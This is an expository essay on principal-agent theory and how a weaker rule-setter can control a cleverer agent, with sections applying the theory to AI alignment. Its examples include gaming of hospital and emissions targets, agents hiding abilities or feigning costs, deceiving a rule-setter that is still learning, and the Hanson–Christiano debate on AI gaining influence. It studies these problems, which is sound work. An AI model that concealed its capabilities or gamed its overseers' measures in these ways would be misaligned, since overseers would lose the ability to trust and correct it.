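A government can also make obedience more rewarding than a coup. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which about half succeeded. Suppose a successful coup is worth 60 to a group of officers and a failed one leaves them with nothing. At even odds, a coup is worth 30 on average, so their careers under civilian rule must be worth more than that. If a larger army raised their odds to 80 per cent, their careers would have to be worth more than 48. This threshold is the agent's security level again, and it rises with the strength of the force the government has created.

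*Quis Custodiet Ipsos Custodes?* (2010), by Timothy Besley and James Robinson, analyses how a government can control its army. Officers weigh what they could gain from a coup now against their future pay, so a government that can't make believable promises about that pay may have to keep a smaller army than it needs for defence. To keep control of the army after 1689, the English Parliament usually authorised military discipline for only about a year at a time. A king who ignored Parliament would soon lose the legal basis for commanding an army, though this restrained him only as long as officers cared about that legal basis.

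### Governing through a better-placed agent

Some governments don't control part of their territory well enough to govern it directly. Rome left its frontiers to client kings, and many states since have relied on local chiefs or warlords to prevent riots, rebellions or tax evasion. *The Political Economy of Indirect Control* (Padró i Miquel and Yared, 2012) asks how such a government should use force when the local agent is better at keeping order, the government can't see how hard the agent tries, and neither side can commit to future behaviour.

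Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chief can spend 2 units a year on keeping order, which cuts the chance of a major riot from 60 to 20 per cent. The government threatens to intervene militarily after every major riot. The effort is worthwhile only if the chief would lose at least 5 units from an intervention, because the effort cuts the chance of one by 0.4, and 5 × 0.4 = 2. A chief who always makes the effort will still suffer an intervention about one year in five. The government may know that the chief has probably done nothing wrong, but it has to intervene anyway, because otherwise the chief would stop making the effort.

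Padró i Miquel and Yared therefore find that repeated, costly interventions are part of the best available policy. In Becker's simplest case, by contrast, a sufficiently severe threat rarely has to be carried out. If the government could commit, the best policy would include permanent interventions, because these would give the chief the strongest reason to prevent riots. A government that can't commit will send troops only if it expects cooperation to resume afterwards.

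The government also has to choose between harsh interventions and long ones. Suppose cooperation saves it 4 a year compared with running the province itself, and it values each year at nine-tenths of the year before. Ignoring later riots, it would accept a cost of up to 36 for an intervention lasting one year, but only about 5.8 a year for one lasting five, so the threat of a long and very harsh occupation isn't believable. Harsher interventions have to be shorter, and beyond some point extra harshness makes the whole punishment milder for the chief.

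The model also predicts that governments will intervene more harshly if the chief finds it harder to keep order, if force becomes easier to use, or if riots do more damage. Only the first change also makes interventions more frequent. Padró i Miquel and Yared compare the model with the early Roman Empire, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and the Chechen wars. In all three, they find temporary, repeated interventions that outside observers often considered excessive. The cases fit the model, but it was designed for situations like these, and governments may also use excessive force out of anger or for political gain at home.

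A chief may also face threats from someone other than the government. Suppose the government and an insurgent group give a chief conflicting orders. The government will impose a loss of 10 for disobedience, and the insurgents will impose a loss of 6. The chief obeys the government and loses 6. But if fleeing the province would mean a loss of only 5, the chief flees, and neither side has anyone to govern through. Making either punishment harsher won't bring the chief back. The government would do better to protect the chief from the insurgents, or to offer a reward of more than 1 for staying.

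## The view that an able party will find gaps in any rules

Even honest enforcers can enforce only what the rules say. A rule that every factory chimney must have a filter doesn't stop a factory from pouring waste into the river, and its engineers may think of doing so before the regulator does. On this view, rules cover only what their author foresaw and can measure, and a more able agent gains more from what the rules leave out. Heavier penalties don't help if the agent hasn't broken a rule.

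### Paying for what can be measured

Around 1990, Americans were arguing about whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics said teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills that tests measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, show when the critics are right.

Suppose a teacher is happy to spend 10 hours a week preparing lessons, and finds each hour beyond that more unpleasant than the last. The hours can go to basic skills, which are tested, or to reasoning, which isn't. Pupils need both, so the value of the lessons is the hours spent on one times the hours spent on the other. A teacher on a fixed wage doesn't mind how the 10 hours are divided. The school asks for five hours on each, and the lessons are worth 5 × 5 = 25.

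Now the school adds a bonus for test results. The teacher works longer, say 14 hours, but spends all of them on basic skills, because every hour spent on reasoning means a smaller bonus. The lessons are worth 14 × 0 = 0. Even a tiny bonus would have this effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that a fixed wage is best in cases like this, even for an agent that doesn't mind risk.

The example is extreme, because the teacher has no preference between the tasks and pupils get nothing from one skill alone. If teaching basic skills also makes it easier to teach reasoning, the case for a bonus is stronger. But in general, when tasks compete for an agent's time and one is hard to measure, that is a reason to weaken the rewards for the others.

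Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why many contracts contain so few incentives. Home renovation contracts rarely penalise delay, although delays are common and disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do, and commercial buyers are better able to specify and check quality, so a builder can't simply hurry and do a worse job. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners keep changing the design, which would cancel any deadline.

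A rule-setter that can offer only weak rewards may do better to ban distractions. Suppose an hour of an employee's work is worth 10 to the employer, and t hours on a private sideline are worth 16t − 2t² to the employee. On a fixed wage, the employee spends 4 hours on the sideline and gains 32, but the employer loses 40 in work, so the employer should ban it. With a commission of 8 per hour of work, the employee stops after 2 hours and gains 24, while the employer loses 20 in work, so a ban would do more harm than good. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure.

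They also suggest dividing the work so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest. The school could then pay one teacher a bonus for basic skills without drawing anyone away from teaching reasoning. The work can't be divided this way when a single action has both a measured and an unmeasured side, such as the speed and quality of a repair.

### Hospital targets in England

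In 2001 the British government began publishing annual star ratings for health service organisations in England, based on about 50 kinds of target. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, call the system "targets and terror", because poor results exposed managers to public shaming and a greater risk of dismissal.

The reported results improved quickly. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in emergency departments. By the spring of 2004, only 5.3 per cent did. In March 2003, almost nobody on an English waiting list had waited more than a year for a planned admission. In the countries without star ratings, the share who had waited that long was 10 per cent in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland.

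Some of the reported improvement had not happened. In 2004–5, official figures showed 96 per cent of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had. An inquiry found evidence that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute target. Better audits could catch false records like these.

Audits are less useful against managers who report accurately but neglect whatever the targets omit. Some hospitals left patients queuing in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. Doctors reported that hospitals had cancelled operations while the government was measuring emergency waits. One hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered. As a result, 25 patients lost their sight over two years,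 and Bevan and Hood think the true number was probably higher.

They conclude that nobody knows how much of the improvement was genuine, because nobody systematically audited the data. The writer Nicholas Timmins, quoted in a research summary from LSE, Bevan's university, had "no doubt" that the system worked and that waits fell sharply. The patient surveys, whose answers hospitals couldn't edit, suggest that emergency departments did improve, though by less than the official figures show. The share of patients who said they had left within four hours rose from 69 per cent in 2002–3 to 77 per cent two years later.

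### Cars that do well in the laboratory

In 2007 the European Union announced a limit on the average carbon emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, measured by a laboratory test of fuel use. Reynaert and Sallee (2019), in *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?*, compared the test results with fuel purchases by more than 250,000 drivers in the Netherlands. Cars released in the late 1990s used about 12 per cent more fuel on the road than in the test, and those released in 2014 used almost 55 per cent more. About 65 per cent of the apparent gain in fuel economy since the policy began did not occur on the road.

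Most of these drivers had company cars and may not have driven like other people, but that wouldn't explain why the gap grew. The gap widened for all ten makes with the most data, and the increase remained after adjusting for car model, distance driven and time of year.

The rules didn't expressly forbid manufacturers to modify the cars they submitted for testing. Manufacturers taped over the seams in the bodywork, removed side mirrors and overinflated the tyres, and they also funded the facilities that ran the tests. In simulations by Reynaert and Sallee, car buyers still gained overall, because cheaper compliance lowered prices by more than buyers lost from the misleading ratings. The harm was to the climate. At $40 of harm per tonne of carbon, the missing emissions reductions were worth about $1.2 billion a year across Europe between 2010 and 2014.

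In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software in diesel cars that recognised an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. Unlike taping over seams, which was not expressly forbidden, using this software was illegal, but both relied on regulators measuring cars under predictable conditions. Researchers had exposed the excess emissions by measuring them on ordinary roads.

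### Who decides when the rules are silent

Regulators can add road tests and count follow-up appointments, but these fixes close only the gaps they have found. Economists call a contract *incomplete* if it doesn't say what should happen in every possible case. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) lists reasons why real contracts are incomplete. The people who write them can't think of everything, and covering every case they do think of would cost too much. They leave out terms a court couldn't check, or put off others until they know more. A party that knows about a gap may keep quiet because pointing it out would give away something valuable.

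One solution is to settle in advance who will decide the cases that the contract doesn't cover. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership* (1986), Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued that owning something means having the right to make those decisions, so the owner of a machine may use it in any way that no contract rules out. In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), Hart and John Moore studied what happens when the parties later revise an incomplete contract.

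Suppose a power station can spend 10 on a boiler that would save 16 by burning a neighbouring mine's coal, but nobody can specify in advance exactly what coal the boiler will need. If the mine is a separate company, it can hold back the right coal until the station hands over half the saving. The station would keep only 8, less than the boiler costs, so it wouldn't buy the boiler. If it owned the mine, it could order the coal, keep all 16 and gain 6. But the mine's manager would have less reason to invest in better ways of digging, because the station could take the benefit of those as well. Authority should therefore go to whichever side's investment matters more.

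In 1999, Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argued that people who can't describe future events may still be able to write contracts as good as complete ones, if they can foresee how those events might affect their payoffs. They can fill in the descriptions when the events occur. This doesn't help a rule-setter that fails to foresee even how much a new action could harm it.

A regulator's licence doesn't have to list every possible harm if it lets the regulator stop any harmful practice it discovers. This closes many of the gaps that worry critics of rules, but the regulator has to notice the practice and understand it. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished in 1997 between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which is actual control over decisions and usually belongs to whoever has the information. A regulator whose staff don't understand a chemical firm's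 processes will mostly approve what the firm proposes. If the regulator learns enough to overrule the firm often, the firm has less reason to investigate new methods. A regulator captured by its industry might also use broad powers in the industry's favour.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this literature to AI by comparing a contract to a reward function, which assigns a value to each outcome for an AI system. In their example, taken from earlier work on AI safety, designers train a robot to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because nothing in its reward function concerns vases. A human worker whose contract also didn't mention vases would walk around it, because law and custom add unwritten terms to the contract and the worker would expect blame or dismissal for breaking the vase.

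Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield don't think designers can write all these customs into an AI system, because customs vary and depend on context. For example, breaking the vase may be acceptable if the boxes hold urgently needed medical equipment. They propose building systems that can predict which actions a community would condemn and weigh that against taking them. This would fill gaps the designers never thought of, but they would still need to ensure that the system predicts correctly and gives its predictions enough weight.

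### A guarantee against unknown actions

The strongest answer to the argument from gaps works even if no one can predict or recognise what the agent might do. *Robustness and Linear Contracts* (Carroll, 2015) considers a rule-setter that knows only a few of the agent's possible actions. The rule-setter sees only the output, can't pay the agent less than zero, and judges each contract by its worst possible outcome.

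Suppose the rule-setter knows one action, which produces output worth y on average and costs the agent c. It offers the agent a share α of whatever the agent produces. The agent could take the known action and expect αy − c. It will choose something else only if that is at least as good, so its expected pay must be at least αy − c. For every unit the agent receives, the rule-setter keeps (1 − α)/α. The rule-setter can therefore count on at least

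[(1 − α)/α] × (αy − c) = y + c − (αy + c/α)

The best share makes αy + c/α as small as possible. Multiplying αy by c/α always gives cy, whatever the share, and two positive numbers with a fixed product have the smallest sum when they are equal. Setting αy = c/α gives

α = √(c/y)

guarantee = y + c − 2√(cy) = (√y − √c)²

If the known action's output y is 100 and its cost c is 25, the rule-setter should give the agent half of the output. The agent can then get 50 − 25 = 25 from the known action, so it will prefer a different action only if its half of that action's output is at least 25. The rule-setter gets the other half, so it also receives at least 25. If the rule-setter could order the known action and reimburse the cost, it would keep 75.

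The rule-setter gets at least 25. If the agent takes the known action, the rule-setter gets 50. In the worst case, the agent has a shortcut that costs nothing and produces just over 50. The agent prefers the shortcut, but can't gain from it without producing something for the rule-setter as well.

A bonus for reaching a target gives much less protection. Suppose the rule-setter pays 50 whenever output reaches 60. The known action is still worth 25 to the agent. If the agent also has a free shortcut that produces exactly 60 slightly more than half the time and nothing otherwise, the shortcut is worth slightly more than 25. The agent therefore takes it, and the rule-setter keeps only about 5 on average. Carroll proves that no single contract guarantees more than the best fixed share, and that offering a menu of contracts doesn't help. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the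 Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, proves that the rule-setter can raise its guarantee by choosing at random between different shares.

The problem is easier when the agent can pay in advance. The agent could pay the rule-setter 75 and keep all the output, so the rule-setter would have its 75 whatever the agent did next. Carroll's contract is for agents that can't pay in advance.

Carroll's contract solves the problem of actions the rule-setter didn't foresee only if all the harm those actions do shows up in the measured output being shared. A firm that shares its revenue with a regulator may still dump waste in the river while the regulator's share stays high. A hospital paid in proportion to the number of new eye patients it sees could still cancel follow-up appointments.

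The agent may also have something to gain on the side. Carroll's model can allow for this if the rule-setter knows a limit on such private gains. If the limit is b, the formulas still hold with c + b in place of c:

| Largest private gain | Share paid to the agent | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 50% | 25 |
| **11** | 60% | 16 |
| **39** | 80% | 4 |
| **75** | – | 0 |

If the agent could gain 75 or more from a harmful action, no contract guarantees the rule-setter anything. Carroll therefore warns against using the model where the agent might steal all the output. The warning applies even more clearly to a general who could take over the state.

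### Choosing which abilities to reveal

Carroll's rule-setter knows that its list of the agent's possible actions is incomplete. *Strategic Disclosure of Action Space in Principal-Agent Contracts* (Deng and Li, 2026) studies a rule-setter that assumes its list is complete. It learns what the agent can do by watching it over many rounds, but the agent chooses which actions to reveal. The rule-setter designs the contract that would be best if the agent had only the actions it has seen.

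Suppose a project is worth 100 if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. The agent can ensure success at a cost of 25. A rule-setter that knew this would pay 25 and keep 75. If it can't check the agent's costs, the agent can act as if success cost it 99 and refuse anything less. The rule-setter then pays 99 and keeps 1, while the agent nets 74. Deng and Li prove that an agent in this position can take the entire surplus.

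If the rule-setter can verify costs, the agent has to incur any cost it wants the rule-setter to believe in. It can still gain by working wastefully. It also shows that it can do the job less thoroughly for less effort, so that the rule-setter thinks only a large reward will secure full effort. Applying Deng and Li's formulas to this project gives the following results:

| | Agent's gain | Rule-setter's gain | Waste |
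|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule-setter knows the agent's options** | 0 | 75 | 0 |
| **Agent chooses what to reveal, costs verifiable** | 27.6 | 27.6 | 19.8 |
| **Agent chooses what to reveal, costs unverifiable** | 75 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the agent spends 44.8 on work it could do for 25. Deng and Li prove that with verifiable costs an agent can always secure at least 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the largest possible surplus. The rule-setter never does better than it would if it knew the agent's true options, and it may get almost nothing.

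Soviet factory managers had reason to produce less than they could. Planners based each year's targets on the previous year's output, so a manager who revealed spare capacity would face a harder target the next year. Bevan and Hood quote the economist Alec Nove's remark that a wise director fulfils 105 per cent of the plan "but never 125 per cent".

The same trick can undermine Carroll's contract, which requires the rule-setter to know the true cost of at least one action. If the agent convinces the rule-setter that the known action costs 64 instead of 25, the formula raises the agent's share from 50 to 80 per cent. The agent then makes a profit of 55 instead of 25, and the rule-setter keeps 20 instead of 50. A rule-setter that suspects this needs evidence about costs from someone other than the agent, such as a competitor that could win the contract by revealing the cheaper method.

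## Does being cleverer help the controlled party?

An agent that hides its abilities gains from knowing something the rule-setter doesn't. A clever agent may have only the same facts as the rule-setter, but it remembers more, calculates faster or plans further ahead. People disagree about how much this helps, and each side can cite theorems. Some think power lies in commitment, so they expect cleverness to matter little once the penalty is fixed, as when an officer has already written a driver's ticket. Others expect it to matter a great deal because they think an able agent will find gaps in any rules.

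### A simple player against a clever one

In *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality*, Gilboa and Samet (1989) study a repeated game between a player who can use any strategy and one who must use a *finite automaton*, a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move determines which state comes next.

The clever player has a *dominant strategy*, one that does at least as well as any other, whichever machine it faces. It experiments until it has worked out how the machine behaves, then plays the best response forever. The experiments don't reduce its payoff, because only the long-run average counts.

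The weaker player can blackmail a cleverer opponent by exploiting its ability to adapt. Suppose two players divide 10 coins every day by each naming a share. If the claims add up to 10 or less, each gets what they claimed. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The weaker player sets up a machine that claims 9 every day. Once the cleverer player discovers this, it does best by claiming 1. If it claimed 5, it would get nothing, and the machine would still claim 9 the next day. The weaker player wins because it can predict that its opponent will adapt to the machine, which can't adapt in return.

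The theorem holds only if the clever player can return the machine to any earlier state. In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang discuss "vengeful" strategies. These may punish an opponent forever for one early move, so experimenting against them is dangerous.

Experiments can also take a very long time. Fortnow and Whang describe a machine that works like a combination lock. It cooperates only after the opponent makes a particular sequence of moves. With 21 states, the sequence is 20 moves long, and finding it can take over a million rounds, or nearly 2,900 years at one round a day.

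A player can even end up worse off by becoming more capable. *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman, 2013) gives an example in which two students share an assignment with ten questions, each of which builds on the one before. They can't exchange work before the deadline. Each student's payoff is one point for every question that either of them solves, minus their own effort. The first student's effort is 0.1 per question. The second student's is 0.1 for each of the first seven questions and 1.1 for each one after that, so the second student will never go beyond the seventh. The first student therefore does all ten, and the second does nothing and gets 10. If the second student became as able as the first, there would also be an equilibrium in which the second did all the work and got 9.

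Sometimes both sides gain from being limited. If two players know they will meet exactly 100 times, neither has a reason to cooperate in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the start. Abraham Neyman showed that cooperation can survive if both players use automata too small to count the rounds. Scott Aaronson explains in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that this backward reasoning relies on strategies such players can't carry out.

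### Why a longer memory may not help

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed how a rule-setter that remembers only the last round can set the terms for an agent with a perfect memory. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player either cooperates or defects. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

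Suppose the rule-setter cooperates with probability p₁ if both cooperated in the last round, p₂ if only the rule-setter did, p₃ if only the agent did, and p₄ if neither did. Let v₁ to v₄ be the shares of rounds that end in each of these four ways. Press and Dyson use determinants, which is why they call the strategies *zero-determinant*, but the mathematician Ethan Akin found a shorter argument. The rule-setter cooperates in a share v₁ + v₂ of all rounds. Every round except the first follows another round, so in the long run this share must equal v₁p₁ + v₂p₂ + v₃p₃ + v₄p₄. Therefore

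v₁(p₁ − 1) + v₂(p₂ − 1) + v₃p₃ + v₄p₄ = 0

This equation stays true however the agent changes the v's. The rule-setter chooses the p's, so it can choose how the equation relates the two players' scores.

Suppose the rule-setter wants its average gain, above the payoff of 1 that each gets when both always defect, to be three times the agent's. Then the average of (its payoff − 1) − 3 × (agent's payoff − 1) must be zero. The fourth column of the table gives this quantity for each outcome. The rule-setter divides the four values by 26 and uses the results as the coefficients in the equation.

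| Last round | Rule-setter's payoff | Agent's payoff | Quantity to average zero | Chance that the rule-setter cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 3 | 3 | −4 | 1 − 4/26 = 11/13 |
| **Only the rule-setter did** | 0 | 5 | −13 | 1 − 13/26 = 1/2 |
| **Only the agent did** | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 |
| **Neither did** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent always defects, both players average 1. If it always cooperates, both players cooperate in 7 rounds out of 11, and only the agent cooperates in the other 4. The rule-setter then averages 41/11, or about 3.73, and the agent averages 21/11, or about 1.91. The agent can't get more than this, so it does best by always cooperating, even though the rule-setter keeps cheating it.

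A longer memory doesn't help the agent escape control. An agent that consults its last thousand rounds still cooperates with some average frequency after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Press and Dyson prove that the scores are the same as if it had remembered only the previous round and used those frequencies.

The rule-setter can also fix the agent's score anywhere between 1 and 3. If the rule-setter's four probabilities are 3/4, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, the agent averages exactly 2 whatever it does. By moving slowly between such strategies, the rule-setter can reward or punish any behaviour without money or force. But it can't fix its own score at the same time. With these probabilities, the rule-setter averages about 3.67 if the agent always cooperates and only 0.75 if the agent always defects.

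These strategies don't favour the weaker player as such, because a cleverer agent could use them against the rule-setter. The advantage goes to whoever fixes a strategy first and sticks to it. Press and Dyson distinguish an agent that only adjusts its behaviour to raise its own score from one that understands that the rule-setter may respond. The second kind can refuse to cooperate until the rule-setter demands less, although this lowers both players' scores in the meantime. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) found that people in laboratory experiments do resist in this way. Refusing achieves nothing if the rule-setter has fixed its strategy and no longer responds to what the agent does.

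Extortion also works badly on other extortioners. If each of two players insists on three times the other's gain, both gains must be zero. *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012) therefore finds that such strategies don't last in an evolving population. They can succeed if players recognise their own kind and treat outsiders differently, but opponents will then evolve to defeat the recognition. *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies* (Glynatsi, Knight and Harper, 2024) reports thousands of computer tournaments using 195 strategies, some based on neural networks. No strategy did well in every kind of tournament.

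### Checking what a more powerful party claims

A rule-setter may have to judge claims it couldn't have worked out itself. Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced *interactive proofs* for this situation in the 1980s. A *verifier* with limited computing power questions a *prover* with unlimited power. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but no prover, however clever, has more than a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one.

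Suppose a colour-blind inspector has two balls that look identical to her, and a dealer says that one is red and the other green. She holds one in each hand, puts them behind her back, and tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them. She then shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. If the colours differ, he can answer correctly every time. If the balls are identical, he can only guess, and his chance of being right 20 times in a row is 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. Being cleverer wouldn't improve his odds, because identical balls give him no information about whether she swapped them.

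The same trick works in mathematics. Suppose the prover claims that two railway networks have different layouts, so that no renaming of the stations would turn one map into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the maps, renames its stations at random and asks the prover which map it was. If the networks have the same layout, the prover can only guess. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that interactive proofs can work for any yes-or-no question a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation would take longer than the age of the universe.

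The guarantee covers only what the test measures, which is whether the dealer can tell the balls apart by any means. If one ball has a scratch that he can see and the inspector has missed, he will pass even though both balls are red. A mirror behind her would invalidate the test, because he could see whether she had swapped the balls. Many claims that matter to regulators, such as that a new chemical is safe, also have no precise mathematical form that a verifier could test in this way.

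A weaker party can also set problems that a stronger one can't solve. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) studies a game in which Alice names a whole number and Bob wins if he finds its prime factors. Traditional game theory predicts that Bob always wins, because it doesn't account for how long he takes. The paper makes each player's payoff shrink with every step of computation. Bob still wins if there is a fast way to factor typical numbers. If there isn't, there are equilibria in which Alice does well, because she can produce a hard number much faster than he can factor it.

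In this model, a faster computer has the same effect as more patience. If payoffs halve every second, they lose a millionth as much value per step on a machine that performs a trillion steps a second as on one that performs a million. Alice can offset this advantage by naming a longer number, unless Bob's speed grows exponentially faster than hers or he discovers a quick method of factoring. Her safety therefore depends on the assumption that no such method exists, which may be wrong.

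### Where cleverness pays

Gilboa and Samet also prove that in a repeated *zero-sum* game, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, the agent, as the clever player, can hold the automaton to its security level.

Suppose a customs guard can watch one of two roads each night, and a smuggler uses one of them. If they pick the same road, the guard gains 1 and the smuggler loses 1, and otherwise the reverse. If the guard follows any fixed routine that a finite automaton could carry out, even one that reacts to the smuggler's past choices, the smuggler can eventually learn it and get through every night from then on. Such a routine therefore can't guarantee the guard a long-run average above −1.

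Fortnow and Whang's comparison of the two kinds of game explains why blackmail doesn't work here. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the machine's move determines how much the clever player can get in that round, so the machine can reward or punish that player. In the customs game, the guard can't do either, because a smuggler who predicts the guard gets 1 whichever road the guard chooses. Seeman proves a related result for any two-player game in which the payoffs always add up to the same total. Raising one player's payoff in every outcome, for instance by making its calculations easier, can't leave that player with less in equilibrium. The second student's advantage depended on both students wanting to finish the assignment.

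Even in pure conflict, being a little cleverer may not be enough. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) models both players as automata. The guard can choose a long list of roads at random and repeat it. If the guard's machine has n states and n is large, a smuggler whose machine has n² or n³ states gains almost nothing from the extra states. To gain a substantial advantage, the smuggler needs exponentially more states than the guard.

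That is less reassuring than it sounds, because each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states a machine can be in. A notebook with room for 100 yes-or-no entries has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states. A smuggler who wrote down the guard's 100-night list could evade the guard once the list began to repeat. The guard would do better to toss a coin every night, which would make the guard's average 0 against any smuggler, however clever.

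Most regulators and firms are only partly in conflict. Both may lose if the firm closes, so the regulator can use closure as a threat. As their interests diverge, the relationship becomes more like the customs game, and the regulator has more to fear from a clever firm and more reason to randomise.

### Misleading a rule-setter that is still learning

Blackmail and extortion both depend on the weaker player knowing what its opponent wants. If the rule-setter has to learn this by watching the agent, the agent has a chance to mislead it.

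In the licence example, suppose the firm would really earn r = 2 a year if closed. The rule "licensed only if clean" would then work, but the regulator doesn't know r, so it tries the rule for a few years. The firm can act as if r were 4 by running dirty and accepting closure, which earns it 2 a year instead of 3 during the trial. The regulator then concludes that no threat will make this firm run clean, and licenses it to run dirty. From then on, the firm earns 5 a year and the regulator gets 1 instead of 4.

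If the firm values each year at nine-tenths of the year before, it gains from the deception as long as the trial lasts ten years or less. A longer trial would deter the deception, but if r really were 4, the factory would have been closed all those years and the regulator would have gained nothing.

*Optimal Private Payoff Manipulation against Commitment in Extensive-form Games* (Chen, Deng and Li, 2022) works out how far such deception can go. If the leader's commitments are not random, the follower can bring about any outcome that gives her at least what she could guarantee herself without knowing anything about him. In the licence example that is 1, which is what the regulator ends up with. The follower can therefore take away everything the leader would have gained from knowing his aims. Chen and colleagues assume that the leader believes what she has learned about the follower. They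 think this is most likely when she deals with huge numbers of followers at once, as online shops do. Some customers already change their credit cards to avoid prices based on their past purchases.

A rule-setter that expects deception can do much better. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) studies a principal who initially knows neither side's payoffs. Each round, the agent receives new private information and reports it, perhaps falsely. The principal sees only the reports and her own rewards. The agent plans ahead but values later rewards less than earlier ones.

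Wu and colleagues' solution relies on delay. Suppose a false report lowers the agent's payoff by 1 immediately and raises it by 20 when the principal acts on the report. If the agent values each round at half the round before, and the principal waits five rounds, the 20 is worth only 20/32, or about 0.63, when the agent decides what to report. That is less than the 1 it would lose, so it tells the truth. The researchers combine this delay with a method of estimating the agent's aims from its reports. They prove that the principal's total loss from having to learn grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds. Over a hundred times as many rounds, her average loss per round is therefore about a tenth as large.

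The method depends on the agent's impatience, so it can work even if the agent is cleverer than the principal. No delay would deter an agent that cared as much about the distant future as about today. Delay also has a drawback for the principal, who must keep using rules that she already has reason to change.

### The argument over economists' models

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson responds to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who fears that people will gradually lose control as AI systems become more capable. Hanson argues that agency theory, the study of principals and agents, has not found cleverer agents to be more troublesome, other things being equal. Its models typically assume perfectly rational agents, yet these agents earn only modest rents. Control is harder when information or actions are hidden, when results are noisy, or when agents are hard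 to replace or can easily coordinate.

Hanson asks the reader to imagine a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing people to manage the kingdom. He suspects the child would do better with more capable people than with less capable ones.

Edward V was twelve when he became king of England in 1483, and within three months his uncle Richard, who was governing on his behalf, had taken the throne as Richard III. Richard succeeded because he controlled soldiers and had custody of the king. A less clever man in the same position might have done the same, so the case is stronger evidence against giving an agent unchecked force than against choosing a clever agent.

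Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied that the models Hanson relies on can't settle the matter. They searched extensively and consulted several specialists in contract theory, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. In nearly all the others, both are perfectly rational or limited in the same way, contracts are enforceable, and the principal knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson add that slight changes to the assumptions often change the results completely, so findings about managers and insurers may not carry over to AI.

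Hanson replied that critics can say of any theory that it hasn't covered every combination of assumptions, and that real principals are often unaware of what their agents can do. If such unawareness caused large failures that existing models missed, he argued, economists would have had good reason to write better models. He thinks the burden of proof lies with those who consider AI a special case.

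Carlier and Davidson are right about the models, which assume that both sides reason perfectly and so can't show what happens when only one does. Hanson's point about rents still holds within its limits. In the earlier example of a regulator buying from a firm with secret costs, the low-cost firm earns 8 because of the gap between the two possible costs, and brilliant managers would earn no more from that gap than competent ones.

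But other things may not stay equal. Suppose the firm's engineers secretly cut its unit cost from 2 to 1 while the regulator's contracts stay the same. The firm's profit doubles from 8 to 16, but the public pays what it paid before, so nothing has gone wrong by Hanson's measure. Christiano expects AI systems to earn ordinary rents and then use what they have accumulated to gain influence over the future. He told Carlier and Davidson that unusually high rents were not his concern. Models of a single contract don't cover how the agent uses its rents, because they measure only what it earns.

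## Can the rule-setter keep its word, and will it be believed?

Most results that favour a weaker rule-setter assume that the rule-setter will do what it announced and that the agent knows this. The machine that claims 9 out of 10 coins every day gets them because it can't change its claim and its opponent learns this. But a regulator can change its mind, and a firm may not see clearly what the regulator has done.

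### When the agent sees the move imperfectly

Suppose a regulator decides each year whether to hire inspectors, who would catch any violation. Inspectors cost the regulator 1, and a violation does harm worth 2. Complying costs the firm 2, and the fine is 4. In each pair of payoffs, the regulator's comes first.

| | Firm complies | Firm violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Regulator hires inspectors** | −1, −2 | −3, −4 |
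| **Regulator hires nobody** | 0, −2 | −2, 0 |

If the firm can't see the regulator's choice, the regulator saves 1 by hiring nobody, whatever the firm does. The firm works this out and breaks the rule, and the regulator gets a payoff of −2. If the firm sees the choice before it acts, the regulator hires inspectors, the firm complies, and the regulator gets −1.

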